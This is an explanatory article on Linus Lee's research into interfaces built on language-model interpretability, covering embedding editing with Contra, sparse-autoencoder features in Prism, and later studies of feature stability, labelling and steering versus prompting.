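# Linus Lee on interpretability as a foundation for human-AI interfaces

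## Why Lee wanted to look inside language models

Linus Lee is an engineer and researcher in New York who studies how AI could help people read, write and think. He argues that people will direct AI well, and use it to think, only if they can see and handle the concepts a model uses internally. He writes online as thesephist, and came to the subject from software jobs at Replit, Hack Club and Spensa. In Every's *Linus Lee Is Living With AI* (2022), he recounts taking 2022 off to study tools for reading and learning, and turning to language models around May or June. Betaworks, a New York startup investor, made him its first researcher in residence. He joined the AI team at Notion, a notes and documents app, in January 2023, according to Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers. He left in August 2024 for the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, partly to spend more time on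 interpretability and interfaces, as he explains in *Joining Thrive Capital* (2024).

### The basic ideas

A language model computes with numbers, so it first has to turn text into them. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text or an image. Screens represent colour similarly, using three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Text needs many more. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288 numbers per word, while Lee's own models use between 512 and 2,048 for a whole passage.

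The *latent space* is the space of all such lists, in which inputs the model treats as similar lie close together. A street map is a simple example, with two numbers for each address and neighbours side by side. A *feature* is a direction in latent space that stands for one recognisable attribute, such as "written in French". In a town built on a slope, "uphill" is such a direction, because walking that way from any house takes you higher.

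*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts and computations. *Steering* means changing a model's output by altering its internal numbers instead of its prompt, the text a user types in. *Direct manipulation* is interface design in which the user acts on a visible object and sees the result at once, as when someone drags a file to the bin.

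### The argument against the text box

Lee made his case in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in an essay on better interfaces to language models. The essay begins by explaining that a language model continues a given text in the way it calculates to be most likely. Two kinds of product follow almost automatically from this. The user can start a paragraph for the model to finish, or the developer can give the model a script for a polite conversation and let the user write one side, as Google did with its chatbot LaMDA.

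Lee thought both were early attempts that would be improved on. When computers gain a new capability, he argued, designers first expose the raw mechanism and only later find better metaphors for it. Windows 98 had everyone working directly with files and folders. Phones still have files, but people browse their photos and playlists without seeing folders. Similarly, most browsers no longer show full web addresses. Given this history, he thought text completion was unlikely to be the best way to use a machine that understands language.

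Lee's more specific complaint about chat was that it makes information hard to keep track of. Someone booking a return flight on a travel site can still see the outbound flight, but in a chat it has scrolled away, and the traveller has to remember it or ask again. The same problem comes up when managing a project, comparing options or following long instructions. Chat works fine for checking the weather or putting on a song. In *Linus's stream*, his public notebook, he had already suggested showing all the flights and letting the user drag the right one onto a calendar, or having the person and the model write a document together. The essay keeps the shared document and describes a command line Lee had built that took plain English, so that he and the model were working on the same files.

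None of this requires anyone to look inside a model. A developer can put a shared document next to a chat window without knowing what an embedding is, and doing so largely answers the complaint about memory. The need to look inside arises at the next step, which concerns the prompt.

Lee wrote that a prompt is a lever attached to a black box. The user enters a prompt, waits, and tries again if the result is wrong. In the follow-up essay, *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), he explains the problem: nobody can vary a piece of text smoothly. A writer who wants a slightly less specific paragraph cannot adjust the prompt by a small amount. He has to try different words and see what they do, and finding them takes some skill.

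Lee wanted instead to act on the text itself. He imagined pointing a model towards a "destination" concept to shift the writing in that direction, dragging a handle on an essay to make it less formal, and dragging one sentence onto another to see the sentences that lie between them. He also argued that work makes people wait for a reward that play gives them at once, so an interface that responded immediately to every small movement would make writing with a model feel more like play.

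The history of files supports this last step less well than it supports the first. Photo and music apps replaced folders by hiding more of the machinery, whereas Lee's handles would expose something inside the model. He could fairly reply that formality is a reader's concept and has nothing to do with machinery. But that reply holds only if the numbers inside the model correspond to concepts like formality, and in 2022 he had no good way to check.

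### Interfaces as an alignment problem

Lee also thought that interface design mattered for more than convenience. In a short note in *Linus's stream*, which he later quoted in the second essay, he concluded, "Interface design, then, is an AI alignment problem."

Lee argued that as AI systems grow more capable and comparatively harder to understand, more depends on the interfaces through which people work with them. Without the right interface, he reasoned, a person facing a superhuman intelligence would be as powerless as a mathematician without modern notation. He saw interfaces and notations as the vocabulary through which people and machines stay "mutually aligned", which makes designing them a form of alignment work. He considered the question of what these interfaces should be at least as important as "the AGI question", which concerns artificial general intelligence, a system that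 matches people across most intellectual work. He ruled out chat, prompt engineering and algorithmic feeds as answers.

Lee has named the change from Roman to Indo-Arabic numerals as the kind of improvement he would like to make to written language. Roman numerals can record the same sums, but long multiplication is much harder with them. In *Research*, his statement of what he is working on, he points out that most notations are "folk notations" that grew out of use and were not designed. He hopes to build new ones from the concepts that neural networks have already learned.

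Safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intend. Lee asks instead whether a person can convey an intention to the system and see how the system has interpreted it. A system can have either kind of alignment without the other. A model might respond correctly to every slider and still do something its makers never wanted when it works alone overnight. A model with excellent goals might botch a job because its only instruction was one vague sentence.

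Google's researchers started conversations with their language model Gopher by giving it a prompt of 800 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lee noted in *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* that most of this prompt told the model how to behave: tell the truth, be respectful and inclusive, avoid common biases and political statements. He therefore saw coarse prompts as a risk as well as a creative nuisance, because the researchers were relying on a page of prose to control the model's behavior. A more precise tool would have let them specify honesty more exactly, but they still would not have known whether the model would stay honest when nobody was using the tool to steer it. The essay does not address that problem.

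Lee wanted a *boundary object* for thoughts, something a person and a language model could both work with. The term comes from sociology, where it means a thing that different communities can all use although each sees it differently. For example, a user sees a file as an icon to drag around, while a programmer sees it as a bundle of data, and neither needs to understand the other's view. Lee wanted people to be able to move these objects around, combine them, and tell at a glance how closely two of them are related and whether they agree. Each object should also keep a record of where its idea came from. He had no candidate for such an object, and said it bothered him that his list of requirements was so vague.

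### From blending sentences to naming directions

In both 2022 essays, Lee granted that mechanistic interpretability was making progress, but he doubted that even a fully understood model would let people feel they were guiding text by touch. At the time, he thought the main obstacle was human perception, because a latent space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and people get lost in more than three or four.

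While building prototypes in the middle of that year, he ran into a different problem. He could group embeddings into clusters, rank them by similarity and find points between two of them, but he couldn't say what any number in them meant. If one embedding had 0.8 in some position and another had 0.3, he couldn't tell a user what the difference meant. He later wrote that without meanings, embedding spaces were "glorified ranking algorithms".

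Lee partly solved this problem with a model called Contra. Most embedding models only turn text into numbers, so a writer can't turn an edited embedding back into text. Contra works in both directions. *Bottleneck T5*, the model's documentation, describes it as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Lee started from T5, an existing Google language model, and trained it on English Wikipedia with 30% of the tokens masked at random. The encoder compresses a passage of up to 512 tokens into a single embedding, and the decoder has to reconstruct the passage from that embedding.

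Editing then comes down to addition. Call the embedding of the original text x and a feature direction v. Lee adds some amount α of v to x, and the decoder rescales the result to length 1 before it turns it back into words:

x′ = (x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖

A small α changes the text slightly. As α grows, v makes up more of the result and x less, so the attribute gets stronger but less of the original passage remains.

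Even without an edit, the round trip can change a text's meaning while keeping most of its words. The sentence about the quick brown fox comes back word for word, but a greeting in which Lee gives his name and says he thinks about the latent spaces of neural network models comes back as a claim to be "named after Linus" and to think about "neural networks of latent space models". Contra does best on text that resembles an encyclopedia, and Lee warns that it may do less well on technical or conversational writing.

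In his October 2023 talk *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, Lee (2023) said that prompting a model feels like steering a car from the back seat with a pool noodle. He then demonstrated how to change a text by editing its embedding. He turned a description of Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora* into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. When he decoded random points near that embedding, the resulting text lost the book's title and replaced Greg with somebody else. When he moved the embedding in a direction he had worked out for "shorter", the description got shorter but kept its topic, and moving it further shortened the description again. He put the versions on a canvas, copied one he liked and moved the copy towards negative sentiment.

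Lee also used the directions to measure text. He had ChatGPT rewrite the description in a pessimistic tone, then measured how far each version lay along several directions. The rewrite scored much further along the negative direction and about the same on length and artistic subject matter. A cruder technique also worked surprisingly well. He joined roughly the first thousand numbers of one text's embedding to the last thousand of another's, and the decoder wrote a readable mixture of the two.

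The canvas followed a failed first version, which Lee described in a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Interfacing with AI, with Linus Lee of Notion*. That version was a flat slice through latent space, with, for example, a sentence about weddings in one corner and one about dinosaurs in another. He ran out of directions to explore almost immediately. In the later version, the user holds down a key to choose an attribute and drags a sentence with the other hand. Dragging further makes the change stronger. This is close to the handle he had imagined in 2022. In the interview, he called the edits "very crude" and the models too small, and said most of his research prototypes were not good enough to be useful. The 2023 demonstrations support his assessment. They are single examples with no success rate, and he failed to add a beach to a photograph of himself by the same arithmetic.

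A deeper limit was that Lee had to think of an attribute before he could look for its direction. He gathered example texts that had the attribute, averaged their embeddings, and used such averages to calculate the direction. He could find "shorter" this way, but not a concept that the model used and he had never thought to test. Near the end of the talk, on a slide he had added at the last minute, Lee pointed to new work from Anthropic, Conjecture and other labs that found such directions automatically. Two months later he began adapting the technique to Contra's embeddings, in an experiment he called Prism.

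By 2024 Lee was describing the gap in understanding between people and models as fundamental, and saying that nobody could build good interfaces to these systems without closing it. In *Seeing Like a Language Model*, Lee (2024) used the example of colour to argue that people need to understand a thing before they can design useful controls for it. Software that stores a shade as red, green and blue gives the user no simple control for brightness, while software that stores it as hue, saturation and brightness does. People could design the second scheme only because they understood light and how the eye perceives it.

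Lee's priorities changed between 2022 and 2024, but his two positions are compatible. In 2022 he doubted that understanding a model would be enough to let people guide text by touch. In 2024 he thought it was necessary, though he never withdrew his earlier doubt. He wrote that year that the number of dimensions was still a problem and in some ways a much worse one, because a designer who once had to make a few hundred unlabelled numbers navigable might now face millions of labelled concepts.

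## Prism, an experiment in reading and editing sentence embeddings

Lee built Prism at Notion between December 2023 and February 2024. A user types in text, Prism lists the features it finds in the text's embedding, and the user can strengthen one and read the result. Lee chose the name because the tool spreads text out like a spectrum of colour. In 2022 he had compared chat to a command line and called for something like a graphical interface to replace it. *A notebook for seeing with language models* presents Prism as a step toward that.

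Other researchers were applying the same technique to the internal states of language models, which represent text token by token. Lee wanted to work with whole sentences, because people think in sentences and paragraphs, and he knew of no one else applying the technique to embeddings at the time.

### Finding the features

Lee started with Minipile, a medium-sized collection of English text. He split it into about 31 million sentences and ran each one through Contra to get its embedding.

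Embeddings are hard to read because a model has to represent far more concepts than an embedding has numbers. The usual explanation of how it does this is *superposition*, in which the directions that represent different features overlap. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but a space with a thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles, so features can share the space with only slight interference. Lee's example is a feature for cooking and one for memory allocation in the programming language C++. Hardly any sentence is about both, so a model can represent them with similar directions and seldom confuse them.

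A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of *activations*, the strengths with which the various features are present, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. For an embedding x, Lee's SAE computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here f is the list of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. The SAE learns the W's, which are tables of numbers, and the b's, which are offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt embedding is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a fixed offset.

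Training adjusts the tables and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the sentences:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² penalises the SAE for rebuilding the embedding badly. The sum of activations, multiplied by λ, penalises it for using features. If λ is 0.1 and a feature has an activation of 0.5, that feature adds 0.05 to the loss, so it is worth using only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.05. If λ were zero, the SAE could rebuild embeddings very well using thousands of features at once, but the result would be unreadable. Setting λ too high would make the SAE switch off features it needs for an accurate reconstruction.

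The SAE learns features without anyone specifying them in advance. The method relies on the assumption that any one text involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. As Lee put it, a text can't be a Python program and a romance novel at the same time. If that's right, the most efficient way to reconstruct an embedding should be to combine the few features present in it.

A high λ at the start of training tended to switch features off permanently, so Lee raised it gradually from zero over the first quarter of the run. Even so, many features never activated, or activated so rarely that he couldn't interpret them. In a good run, a histogram of how often each feature activated showed a second, smaller bump, which contained the readable features.

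### Labelling the features

Each feature the SAE finds is a direction without a name. Lee had GPT-4 name the features because there were thousands, too many to label by hand. He showed GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences that most strongly activated each feature, along with sentences that did not activate it. GPT-4 had to find the most specific attribute that only the first group shared and write a label of four to eight words.

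GPT-4 tended to choose labels that were too general, such as "Coherent, factual English sentences", which fits almost anything. Lee therefore scored each label by asking GPT-4 what percentage of the strongly activating sentences the label fitted, asking the same about the non-activating sentences, and subtracting the second figure from the first. A label that fits 90% of the strongly activating sentences and 10% of the others scores 0.8, while a general label that fits 98% and 97% scores only 0.01.

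This was much cheaper than OpenAI's earlier method, in which a language model reads the label and tries to predict the feature's activations. Lee found that the score agreed with his judgement of the labels, and he used it to compare training runs without reading the labels.

Some labels name topics, such as "Railway and Train References", and others name grammar or form, such as "Presence of modal verbs" or "Starts with the letter 'L'". In a live demonstration, Lee entered a paragraph about Taylor Swift, and Prism listed features for lists, dates and female pronouns.

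### Three ways to edit a sentence

Lee compared three ways of editing an embedding on a two-sentence description of his own research, using a feature labelled "Nautical terms and situations".

*Addition* pushes the embedding along the feature's direction, as in Lee's 2023 experiments. *SAE intervention* runs the embedding through the SAE, sets the nautical activation to a new value and rebuilds the embedding. It then adds back the part of the original that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Feature gradients*, which Lee invented, starts from the result of addition and corrects it in small steps. The table shows what each method did to the end of the passage.

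| Method | End of the passage |
|---|---|
| Original | "help us become clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" |
| Addition | "enabled sailors and engineers to make more fragile and colorful vessels" |
| SAE intervention | "help crews become more proficient and more brilliant navigators" |
| Feature gradients | "trains her crew to become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

Addition produces a strongly nautical text but loses most of the original wording. Feature gradients keeps "thinkers and more prolific" and still mentions the crew. All three versions also turn the original's first-person author into "she" or "her", a change unrelated to ships. Contra can alter a text even without an edit, so the decoder may have caused some of this.

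Adding a feature to an embedding also changes other features, because features overlap. Lee's example is economics and the US government. The two often come up together, so their directions in a model may partly overlap, and adding a lot of one also moves the text towards the other.

A case with two dimensions shows the problem and the remedy. Let feature A have the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8), and take a text whose embedding is (1, 1). As a simplified version of the SAE's reading, multiply the embedding by each direction, number by number, and add up:

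A = 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1

B = 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4

Now suppose a writer wants A to be 3 and everything else to stay the same. Adding 2A moves the embedding to (3, 1), which sets A to 3 but also raises B from 1.4 to 2.6. At (3, −0.5), A is still 3, and B is 3 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, its original value. The second number has to fall to cancel the increase in B caused by moving along A.

Lee's feature gradients method looks for points like (3, −0.5), where the SAE returns the activations the user wants, with a new value for the chosen feature and the old values for the rest. It adjusts the embedding over 500 steps by default to reduce the squared difference between the wanted activations and the actual ones. In the toy case, this difference can reach zero. A real SAE may have 8,000 features, while the embedding has only 1,024 numbers to adjust, so there may be no exact match, and the method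 finds a good approximation instead.

SAE intervention is harder to justify. Lee expected it to be cleaner than addition because the SAE has learned to undo some of the interference between features. But in his equations, the SAE rebuilds an embedding by adding up feature directions. If only the nautical activation changes and the leftover part is added back unchanged, the embedding moves only along the nautical direction. In the toy case, setting A to 3 this way gives (3, 1), the same point as addition. If Lee's addition method uses the same direction, the two methods differ only in how far they move the embedding.

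Lee's two rewrites differ, but the difference may be due to chance. When he repeated an edit in his demonstration, he got a different version of the paragraph, so one output per method can't establish which method is better. After making hundreds of edits, he thought addition worked best for broad changes of topic or voice, where related features should change together, and feature gradients worked best for narrow changes, such as adding a particular word or number. He said this view came from experience and that he had not studied it rigorously.

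### How far Lee's own results go

Some of the edits are impressive. Turning up the feature "Written in French language" produced broken but recognisable French, even though the model's training text was mostly filtered for English. Lee also applied features for historical analysis, baking and sailing to the same passage and got a sentence about shipwrecks and cake decorations that reflected all three. He acknowledged that he had picked such examples by hand, had not studied the features systematically, and still found prompting a larger model the better way to edit text. So there is no figure for how often an edit works or how much it usually damages the rest of the text.

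As Lee also pointed out, the labels are limited because GPT-4 saw only the sentences that activated a feature most strongly. For example, a feature that responds strongly to baking and weakly to any mention of gifts will be labeled "baking" with a high score, but a user who turns it up slightly may get a sentence about gifts.

Lee wrote that SAEs can recover "tens of thousands" of interpretable features from embeddings of 512 to 2,048 numbers. That can be true only if one adds up the dictionaries, or sets of features, of several models. He trained SAEs 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as wide as the embedding, but only those eight times as wide gave good results. The largest of these dictionaries has 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 entries, including dead ones. The dictionaries also overlap, and all four of his main SAEs, for example, have features for Christianity.

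Lee called Prism a proof of concept. In his newsletter *Revival* (June 2024), he wrote that he planned to move on to stronger embedding models, image encoders and perhaps chat models such as Llama 3, because he thought realistic uses depended on this move.

### What later research found about SAE features

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and Ye, 2024) is the closest follow-up, and it supports the basic idea. O'Neill, Wu and Ye trained SAEs on embeddings of more than 420,000 computer science and astronomy abstracts. They also found readable features, and used them to adjust the meaning of search queries. Most other research has tested SAEs on the internal states of language models, so its numbers don't transfer directly to Prism. But the method is much the same, and Prism could easily have the problems found in that research.

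One of them is stability, meaning whether a feature turns up again when someone retrains the SAE from a different random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the features of SAEs that differed only in their starting point. Two SAEs shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A feature can therefore have a sensible label and still not appear in a second run.

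Prism has an advantage in the kind of SAE Lee used, which has ReLU and a penalty on total activation. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs of this kind than between newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features, k, active at a time.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this average combines many features that came back nearly every time with a smaller group that almost never did. The unstable features responded mainly to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing these features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same region of the space in every run, but the SAEs apparently divided it up differently each time.

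Settings and training time also affect how many features are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used a very small model, Pythia-70m. After a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features were stable with k at 64, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. Among the features they could class as clearly stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Lee's SAEs went through 31 million embeddings twice, near the low end of that range. His SAEs were of a different kind, so the 15% isn't an estimate for Prism, but a retrained Prism might well have a noticeably different list of features.

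This instability matters less for a writing tool, because a product can ship one SAE and never retrain it, so its sliders will keep having the same effects. It is a bigger problem for Lee's other claim, that the features are the terms in which the model itself understands a text. Asked in 2024 whether features are the same across different language models, Lee said that they generally are. The later results show that even one model can yield different lists of features.

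A second problem is completeness. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones trained on the same model. Some of these features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE had been missing something. But larger SAEs also merged concepts. One had a feature for Einstein that the researchers could break down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The penalty on activations encourages merging, because one feature for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

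Their result also complicates one of Lee's observations. He noticed that larger embedding models had more specific features. The smallest model had a general feature for Christian themes, while the largest had one for apocalyptic themes and another for interpreting Bible verses. Lee attributed this to the models, but his dictionaries were always eight times as wide as the embedding, so they grew along with the models. A larger dictionary can produce more specific features even when the model stays the same.

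Labels have turned out to be less reliable than their scores suggest. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues (2025) gave each feature five descriptions instead of one. Their method is unrelated to Lee's, despite the name. They had a language model write new text to fit each description, then checked whether that text activated the feature more than ordinary text did. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85 for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.57 and 0.54 for two sets of SAE features. Descriptions of the same feature were also more alike in the 0.54 set than in any other they tested, so a mixture of concepts probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

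*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of how this happens. A public database described one feature as web development instructions, but text written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature was about the programming language Dart. Lee's score could miss a mistake like this because it tests a label only on sentences he already has. If the non-activating sentences include nothing about web development, a label that is far too broad still looks precise.

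In *DECODE*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), three human experts each spent about two hours with a dictionary of 16,384 features, the same size as Linus Lee's largest, and concluded that 45% to 51% of the features had good explanations. These percentages are rough, because each expert judged only around a hundred features by hand and a classifier extended the verdicts to the rest. One feature they examined responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own, and each label looks fine unless someone compares the two. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by automatic scores alone, they classed 58% of those with no coherent pattern as well explained. Lee's score works differently, but he too used it in place of human review.

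Lee took his successful edits in Prism as suggestive evidence that the SAE had found real units of meaning and not just correlations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference by training SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. These constrained SAEs scored 0.73 on a standard test of editing, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. An edit in such a test might try to move Paris to Japan while leaving its inhabitants speaking French. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90.

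The directions kept "close to random" could still learn to some extent. When Korznikov and colleagues froze them, editing scores fell to around 0.6. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. But it considerably weakens Lee's inference, because a feature can be useful for editing without being a concept the model uses. Running the same comparison on Contra would show how much of Prism's editing depends on what its SAE learned.

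## Writing and research tools built on a model's features

Prism worked on a sentence or two at a time. In June 2024, Lee published *Synthesizer for thought*, an essay about the tools people might build if the same technique worked on whole books and libraries.

Lee's argument starts with music. For most of history, people made sounds by rubbing strings, hitting things and blowing through tubes. Then they learned that a sound is a combination of overlapping waves, and built devices that could split a recording into its waves and turn numbers back into sound. This led to the synthesizer, which assembles a sound from waveforms and filters, so a designer can attach any control to it, from a keyboard to a touchscreen, and musicians can swap sounds as files. Lee saw the same pattern in colour. Photographers used to edit pictures with chemicals in a darkroom, but now they use software filters that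 do arithmetic on colour values, and they talk about saturation, hue and contrast.

Lee thought that language models had learned a mathematical model of language, and that this should lead to new instruments for thinking. He ended the essay with a mock history from the future, in which people have "understood the physics of ideas", and left the name of the resulting instrument blank.

### How far the comparison with sound holds

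A sound engineer can split a chord into pure tones, then add them back together and get exactly the same chord. Any two engineers will find the same tones, because the theory fixes the components in advance. Turning up the tone at 440 hertz doesn't change the one at 660 hertz.

Features have none of these properties. An SAE reconstructs an embedding only approximately, retraining it may produce different features, and turning up one feature often affects others. Unlike a frequency, which is just a number, a feature also needs a name, and the one a language model generates may be wrong.

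Adding a feature to a sentence can remove some of its existing content, whereas adding a bass line on a mixing desk doesn't remove the violin. In one of Lee's examples, he took the sentence "A synthesizer produces music very differently than an acoustic instrument" and added a feature for discussions about parenthood. The result was "A parent often produces music differently from their children," which keeps the music and the comparison but loses the synthesizer.

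Colour is a closer analogy. The three numbers a screen uses for a colour describe what the human eye registers, and very different mixtures of light can look identical. Photographers can work well with this model even though it leaves out most of the physics. Similarly, a writer can try a slider marked "formal", read the result and decide whether to keep it, even if the direction behind the slider mixes in a little of something else. Someone looking at a chart of a concept across a thousand documents can't check it so easily. So the analogy supports Lee's writing tools better than his research tools, which need the features to be accurate.

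### Designs for reading and writing

In a working prototype of the heatmap, Lee loaded the opening of *Moby-Dick* and chose a feature labelled "Water-related and Natural Environment Context". The tool used yellow to highlight sentences about sailing, the ocean and Manhattan's waterfront. He imagined doing this to thousands or even millions of books and PDFs. A researcher would switch on "mention of geopolitical conflict" and "escalating rhetoric", then zoom in on the bright patches. An ordinary search returns a ranked list of a few dozen items, but a heatmap would also show where in the collection the matches lie.

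*Moby-Dick* is an easy test, since a plain search for "sea", "ship" and "water" would pick out much of the same passage. Detecting escalating rhetoric would be a much better test because it has no fixed vocabulary, but Lee didn't demonstrate this.

The essay's other designs were sketches or descriptions:

- **Spectrogram.** A reader swipes in from the edge of a phone screen and sees a coloured strip beside the story. Each column of the strip stands for one concept, such as narrative tension, and shows how strong it is at each point in the text.
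- **Track view.** This copies music software, with sentences in place of bars and features in place of instruments. A writer could turn technical depth down for the introduction and up again later.
- **Style controls.** A toolbar offers sliders for narrative, quotes and technical content next to the usual formatting buttons.
- **Semantic diff.** When the writer hovers over a control such as "Figurative language", alternative versions of the selected passage fan out like playing cards.

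Lee noted that the semantic diff might require too much reading, and suggested colouring each word by whether the edit would make it more or less likely. Sliders for text generally have this problem because people have to reread a paragraph to see what changed, whereas they can see a photograph change at a glance.

Lee also wanted a shared library of styles, from which writers could download a narrative voice or a speaking tone. Owners of the OP-1 synthesizer already swap sounds on a community website, and photographers buy and sell filters. People also share prompts with a similar effect, such as ones that ask ChatGPT to explain a topic as Richard Feynman would. Lee thought features would be more powerful because they combine "much more cleanly than textual instructions in prompts".

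Lee didn't discuss the practical obstacle that a feature direction is specific to the model it came from. A downloaded style would have to be translated before it worked in another model, whereas people can paste a prompt into any chatbot. He may have thought this was solvable, since he had experimented with mapping his embeddings onto one of OpenAI's models.

### From a typed thought to a chart

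A month later, Lee combined several of these ideas in a talk, *A notebook for seeing with language models*. The notebook treats a document as a collection of concepts instead of words.

Lee starts by typing that he wants to create a community of researchers interested in computing, AI and interfaces. The notebook brings up related images, PDFs and notes from his library. When he hovers over a document, the notebook highlights the part of his sentence that brought it up. A sidebar lists the concepts in his sentence, and pointing at one shows which documents share it. He selects two concepts, large industrial research bets and AI, to find documents that express both. A heatmap then marks each concept in its own colour and shows where the two occur together.

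Next he groups three concepts about large-scale creative collaboration into a new one called "collective creative project ideas". He can now chart how prominent this concept is in his library over time. He compares it with a concept for interviews with creative leaders such as film directors, finds that the two are related, and opens a scatter plot to look more closely.

Lee called these screens "early design explorations" and didn't offer software to try in the talk. But at least some of the data was real. While preparing the talk, he found the link with film directors in his own dataset, and it surprised him. Such a discovery is the best argument for the notebook, because people mostly use a search box or chatbot to answer questions they have already thought to ask.

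However, two concepts can be correlated for different reasons. The documents may discuss both, or the two features may overlap inside the model, so that the same passages activate both. The scatter plot could look the same either way. Lee would have to read some of the documents to find out which explanation is right, and he doesn't describe doing so.

The talk also leaves out how the notebook combines the three activations into the custom concept. If it adds them, a document with 0.9 on one concept and zero on the others gets the same score as a document with 0.3 on all three, although only the second combines the ideas. Taking the smallest activation would give them scores of 0 and 0.3, but would miss documents that express two of the ideas strongly but not the third. The chart over time could look quite different depending on this choice.

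### Models as lenses

Lee posted *Updates on 2024/6/18* (2024) five days before the synthesizer essay. He wrote that everyone seemed to be using mechanistic interpretability to interact with models in richer ways, but that the "real trillion dollar idea" was to use it to interact more directly with information. He called models "just lenses to information".

The notebook illustrates what he meant. The model processes the documents, and the user then explores them by the concepts it found, without trying to change how the model behaves. One reason Lee gave in *Linus's stream* for valuing this so highly was his suspicion that language models work well mainly because they represent knowledge better than text does, much as better numerals made arithmetic easy. If he's right, that representation is the most valuable thing in a model, and chatting is an indirect way to use it.

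A person controlling a model can usually see whether it did what they wanted, since a slider with the wrong label produces text that is visibly wrong. Mistakes are harder to notice when someone uses the model to learn about the documents, because a concept with the wrong label can still produce a plausible chart.

Benabdallah (2026), a design researcher at the University of Washington, takes this concern further in *Interpretative Interfaces*. Like Lee, she wants non-experts to handle a model's internal representations directly, but she wants them to examine the lens itself. In her design, a reader picks a token and follows it through the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, watching its position shift as the model takes in the context. The reader can annotate each step, much as medieval readers annotated manuscripts in the margins.

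Benabdallah argues that every visual display is an interpretation, so an interface should make it obvious that someone constructed it. Lee's notebook could benefit from this approach, because its chart of "collective creative project ideas" depends on a particular model, SAE and set of machine-written labels, and changing any of them might change the curve. Benabdallah has not yet evaluated her own design. Her prototype uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and she plans workshops with scientists, educators and artists.

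### Steering compared with prompting

Far more researchers have worked on controlling models than on Lee's lenses. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers added to a model's internal state in order to steer it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the common recipe. Researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in some behaviour, record the model's internal state at one layer for each text, and subtract the average for one group from the average for the other. While the model writes, they add the resulting vector v to its internal state h:

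h′ = h + αv

Lee used this same arithmetic to make a description shorter, with α again setting the strength. But Lee edited the embedding of a finished passage and then decoded it, whereas steering researchers usually change a chat model's state while it writes a reply and measure whether the reply shows the behaviour.

This difference may matter. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that, in tests on three chat-style models, the strongest vectors came from the moment when a model was about to produce the behaviour. The behaviour's appearance in the source text wasn't enough. Results from chat models therefore may not carry over to Contra, but they are relevant to the chat models Lee hoped to move on to.

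Lee conceded in 2024 that editing with Prism was not yet competitive with prompting a larger model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *AxBench* by using the same models, two versions of Google's Gemma 2, for both methods. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features and tried to work each one into answers to ordinary instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to put before the user's request. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the user asks how to make a cake and the added instruction is to mention programming constructs.

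A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade reduces it sharply. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects text that contains the concept.

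| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

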